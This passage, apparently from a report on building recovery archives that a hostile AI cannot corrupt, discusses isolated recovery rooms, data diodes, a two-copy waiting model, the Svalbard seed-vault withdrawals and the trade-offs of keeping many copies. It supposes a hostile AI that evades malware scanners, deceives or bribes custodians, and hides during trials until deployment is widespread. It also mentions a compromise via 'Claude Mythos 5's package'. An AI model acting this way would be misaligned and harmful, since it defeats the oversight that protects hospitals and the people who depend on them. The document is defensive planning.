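Companies already build rooms of roughly this kind. *Isolated Recovery Environments* (Rye, 2025) describes the approach of Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Backups move only from the company's everyday network into the isolated one. In a staging area, staff check the backups' hashes, scan them for malware and compare them with earlier backups believed to be good. Approved backups go into storage that nobody can overwrite, encrypted with keys that are never stored on the everyday network.

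To restore a system, the company starts it in a quarantine network where machines can't communicate with one another. Staff work on it through a console from one dedicated workstation. Once they verify that the system is clean, they move it to a second network for rebuilt systems.

Rye designed this for companies facing ransomware gangs and hostile states. Malware scanning would probably fail first against an attacker more skilled than the defenders. Scanners look for known malicious code or suspicious behaviour, and a skilled enough attacker can write code that avoids both. A scanner also has to open the files it examines, so a malicious file can compromise it. The security firm whose scanner installed Claude Mythos 5's package lost its credentials that way.

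Comparing a backup's size and structure with earlier versions would catch a careless attacker, but a careful one could match both. A hash recorded on paper is much harder to defeat, but custodians have no earlier hash to compare for a new driver or update.

The physical barriers should hold best. Rye allows one-way transfer through either a data diode (hardware that can carry data in only one direction) or software that opens a connection for a limited time. An attacker might find a flaw in the software, but even a skilled attacker can't send a signal back through a fibre with a transmitter at only one end. Storage that physically cannot be rewritten should hold for the same reason. The quarantine network is somewhere in between. Rye uses a virtual network, which depends on the equipment that enforces it, so separate cables would be stronger.

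Even a perfect one-way link prevents only some of the losses. A link into the room prevents leaks but can still let malicious files in, while a link out of the room stops the attacker from altering what is inside but lets them study everything that leaves. Installing both creates a two-way connection. Rye notes that restored systems may eventually have to move back to the rebuilt everyday network, and custodians will face the same need when they start distributing software. They could send it out on disks and never let a used disk back in.

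Custodians must also make sure that the barriers exist, and someone should follow each cable to its end to check. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* lists a failure in which responders trust a network diagram that omits real connections, such as a supplier's remote access.

An attacker who gets malicious code past every scan still can't send data backwards through a data diode. Custodians facing a superior attacker should therefore rely less on detecting malicious code and more on limiting what undetected code can do.

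### The waiting model with two copies

A second copy changes the calculation about waiting. In the one-copy example, the environment had a 60 percent chance of being clean today and 90 percent next month. Waiting was worth 0.80 and opening now 0.60, so waiting was better by 0.20.

Suppose custodians have two copies and open one at a time. Three assumptions carry over or follow from the earlier figures:

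- An environment that is hostile now has a 75 percent chance of being clean a month later. This gives the same 90 percent as before, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.
- Each month of waiting preserves 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, of the archive's expected value.
- Opening a copy in a hostile environment always fails.

We now assume that a failed opening has a 20 percent chance of also spoiling the other copy, perhaps because the attacker discovers where it is. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that sealed copies last or decay together, and that custodians always notice a failure and try the remaining copy a month later.

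If they open one copy now, they succeed at once in 60 percent of cases. In the other 40 percent, the second copy has to escape the failure (0.8) and the environment has to become clean (0.75), and success then comes a month late (0.891):

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.891 ≈ 0.81

If they wait a month before opening the first copy, they succeed in 90 percent of cases. In the other 10 percent, they may succeed with the second copy after another month:

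0.9 × 0.891 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.891² ≈ 0.85

A second copy adds 0.21 to the value of opening now but only 0.05 to the value of waiting, because custodians who wait are less likely to need it. The advantage of waiting therefore falls from about 0.20 to 0.04.

The second copy raises S, Axelrod and Iliev's term for the probability that a resource will still be usable after it is used, and a higher S favours earlier use. The more likely it is that a single event would destroy both copies, the smaller the increase in S.

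| Chance that a failed opening spoils both copies | Open one copy now | Wait a month | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Two copies that always fail together are worth no more than one. If the chance of losing both is below about 3 percent, opening one now is slightly better than waiting.

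A second copy also lowers the amount of harm from delay that justifies opening now. With a 20 percent chance of common-cause loss, opening now is better if a month's delay does harm equal to more than about 15 percent of the archive's value, compared with 33 percent for a single copy. The confidence at which custodians should stop waiting falls from 0.89 to about 0.77.

These results depend heavily on whether custodians notice that an opening has failed. If they notice only half of the failures, they won't use the second copy after the other half, and the advantage of waiting rises from 0.04 to about 0.12. In the model, an unnoticed failure does as much harm as one that spoils both copies. Better ways of detecting interference can therefore help as much as more independent copies.

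### Seeds from Aleppo

People have already withdrawn material from a backup archive during a disaster and then refilled it. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a cold store inside a mountain on the same Norwegian archipelago as GitHub's film archive, holds spare samples for seed banks around the world. One of these seed banks, ICARDA, is a research centre for farming in dry regions that had its main collection near Aleppo in Syria. ICARDA sent 116,484 samples to the vault between 2008 and 2014, including several shipments after the war had begun.

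By 2015 the seed bank near Aleppo could no longer operate. According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019), ICARDA withdrew its samples in three batches (September 2015, 2017 and August 2019) and used them to establish new collections in Lebanon and Morocco. The vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* puts the first batch at 38,073 samples and the second at 54,354. Staff sowed the first batch in November 2015. By the time of the last withdrawal, ICARDA had sent new seed for 42,729 samples back to Svalbard, most of it grown from the returned material.

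ICARDA opened its archive in stages. It took out about a third of its samples first, so the other two-thirds would still have been in the mountain if that planting had failed. It also grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, well away from the war. Custodians might not find a similarly safe place, because a hostile AI could be present wherever there are networked computers. They would have to use an isolated room instead.

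The withdrawals did not use up the vault either. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that the vault now holds more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 seed banks.

ICARDA could replace the seeds it withdrew because seeds multiply, and because a sample loses no value when someone else has the same variety. But *A Critical Review of the Current Global Ex Situ Conservation System* calls growing new seed from stored samples costly and rather risky, since a sample can lose some of its genetic diversity in the process. Software is easier to replenish because a digital copy can be exact, and a hash can confirm that it is.

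A stolen private key can't be replenished, because it is useful only while nobody else has it. Even if custodians replace it, they can't take back anything the attacker has already signed or read with it. Custodians can therefore refill a recovery archive that consists mostly of public software, much as the seed vault was refilled, but not one that depends on secrets.

### More places to attack

Every extra copy needs a building and people to look after it. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance per year of being destroyed and, separately, a 2 percent chance of leaking what it holds. With two independent sites, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04 percent, but the chance of at least one leak is about 4 percent, rising to about 18 percent with ten sites.

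The best number of copies depends on what is in them. A leak of public source code does little harm, so builders could reasonably store it in dozens of places, but they should keep private keys in very few places or split them. A widely copied archive is also harder to keep secret, and a hostile AI would have more custodians it could try to deceive or bribe. Rye warns companies to protect their isolated environments against insider sabotage as well as ransomware.

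Money also limits independence. Baker and colleagues note that using different kinds of hardware and software raises the cost of buying and maintaining them and of training staff. A government with a fixed budget might have to choose between ten identical copies and three independent ones. For a recovery archive, the three independent copies would usually be better, because a single flaw could ruin all ten identical ones.

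### An attacker that waits for full deployment

Opening in stages works only if an attacker reveals itself during the early stages. An AI that understands the plan could leave the clinic alone and wait until thousands of hospitals had installed the software, because interfering at the clinic would gain it one small system and warn the custodians. In that case, a successful trial would give the custodians no evidence that wider installation is safe.

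Human attackers have stayed hidden for much longer than custodians could practically run a trial. Axelrod and Iliev describe Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and escaped detection for 17 months. It changed the speed of some machines in short bursts and kept the control panel from showing the change. They also cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks that use previously unknown flaws. If discovery were equally likely on every day of an attack, a one-month trial would catch only about 9 percent of such attacks. Custodians watching one small system closely should do better, but an AI might also hide better than human attackers do.

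Custodians can make it harder for the attacker to time its attack. They could vary the size of the batches and keep the number of installations secret, so that malicious code can't easily distinguish a trial from full deployment. They could also give different regions different software to limit the damage from any one hidden flaw. Code that waits for a certain date or a remote command could still get past these measures.

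The best protection is to keep at least one independent copy sealed long after distribution seems to have succeeded. If the attacker strikes a year later, hospitals will lose their restored systems, but custodians will still have a copy to rebuild from. They would first have to find out how the attacker got in, or the last copy could fail in the same way.
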